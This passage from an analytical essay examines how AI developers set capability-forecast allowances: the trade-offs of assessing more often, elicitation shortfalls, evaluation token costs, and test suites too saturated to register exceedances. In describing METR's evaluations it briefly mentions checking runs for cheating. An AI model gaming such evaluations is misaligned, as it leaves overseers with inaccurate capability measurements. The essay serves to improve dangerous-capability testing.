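Predictions from one method tend to fail together. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* notes that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were all ahead of METR's trend of one doubling every seven months. One slope that was too low would explain all four misses, but the adaptive rule would treat them as separate events. With the settings used above, three exceedances in a row would push the working rate below zero and make the allowance infinite, although re-estimating the slope would probably solve the problem.

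### Assessing more often

A developer can also reduce the allowance it needs by shortening the interval between assessments. Suppose capability is rising by 29 points a year, the recent rate in METR's graph for Anthropic, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points a year for the uncertainty in that rate. Individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The elicitation shortfall averages 3 points with a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier invented example. If these errors are independent and normal, the allowances for a 5% failure rate, leaving out post-release enhancement, are:

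| Interval | Expected growth | Expected shortfall | Margin for uncertainty | Total allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14.5 | 3 | 5.9 | 23.4 |
| 3 months | 7.25 | 3 | 4.5 | 14.7 |
| 6 weeks | 3.6 | 3 | 4.0 | 10.6 |

Halving the interval halves both the expected growth and the forecast error from a wrong trend. If the true rate is 50% higher than the fitted one, capability after six months is 7.25 points above the forecast, which exceeds the margin of 5.9. After three months the difference is 3.6 points, which is within the margin of 4.5.

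The shortfall is the same in every row. Even if growth and scatter were zero, the developer would need 6.3 points to cover what its tests had missed, and only better elicitation can reduce that amount.

More frequent assessments also create more chances to exceed the allowance. If each assessment has a 5% chance of an exceedance, two independent assessments a year give a 10% chance of at least one, and four give 19%. To keep the yearly chance at 10%, each quarterly assessment would need a chance of about 2.5%, which raises its allowance from 14.7 to 15.5 points. That is still about 8 points less than the six-month allowance.

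Testing mainly requires time and computing power. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a typical evaluation as about 1,000 runs, six for each task, plus checks for cheating and for runs that needed a larger token budget. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. If each one took two weeks, a developer that tested every six weeks would spend a third of its time on evaluations, and at 29 points a year, capability would rise by about one point during each.

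Hurried tests can also miss more, which is why Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in 2024. In the table, going back to three months saves 8.7 points. Poorer testing would cancel that saving only if it raised the expected shortfall from 3 points to 11.7. At Anthropic's earlier growth rate of 7.6 points every six months, the shorter interval would have saved only 3.8 points of expected growth, so the longer one was easier to defend then than it is now.

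Better elicitation draws on the same money. Running each of AISI's 71 hacking tasks five times could use up to 18 billion tokens at a limit of 50 million per run, compared with 0.9 billion at 2.5 million. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, testing one model would cost up to $18,000 instead of $900. AISI is trying to find the smallest token budget that gives an informative result, and to forecast high-budget performance from cheaper runs. If that works, developers could run cheap tests often and expensive ones occasionally. They would have to keep checking how well the cheap tests predict the expensive results, because newer models gain more from large budgets.

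### When tests can't register an exceedance

All of these methods need tests that can measure capability above M + A, because only such a measurement can contradict an allowance. In May 2026, METR warned that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". If a developer had measured a model's time horizon at 12 hours and allowed for one doubling, a later model would have exceeded the allowance only with a horizon above 24 hours, which the suite could not reliably measure. The suite also could not have settled whether Cotra's median of 24 hours was too low. It had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of them at least once.

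Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, provide a simple model of this problem. They place dangerous abilities on one scale and describe how well the tests cover each part of it by a sensitivity r. If r is constant above a threshold T, the chance that the tests detect a model with capability C above the threshold is

1 − exp(−r(C − T)).

With an illustrative sensitivity of 0.5 per point, the chance of detection reaches 95% only when the model is 6 points past the threshold. Doubling the sensitivity reduces this to 3 points. If no tests exist above the threshold, r is zero there and the chance stays at zero, however capable the model becomes. Bova and colleagues recommend building some tests close to the current frontier and others well beyond it.

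If analysts record a success whenever a saturated test shows no failure, the adaptive rule will wrongly reduce the allowance, because the test can no longer detect failures. In the earlier example, ten such false successes after release 6 would raise the working failure rate from 3% to 8% and reduce the allowance from 13.6 points to 12.2. Analysts can avoid this by recording a third result, "undetermined", and leaving the allowance unchanged until a harder test settles the case.

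Harder tests introduce other errors and cost more to run. Newsroom America reports that the human times for the long tasks in METR's November update are only estimates. According to AISI, an hour-long task uses millions of tokens and week-long work uses billions. Running each of 20 week-long tasks six times, at one billion tokens per run, would use 120 billion tokens. At the assumed price of $1 per million tokens, each assessment would cost $120,000, so moving from two assessments a year to four would raise the yearly cost from $240,000 to $480,000.
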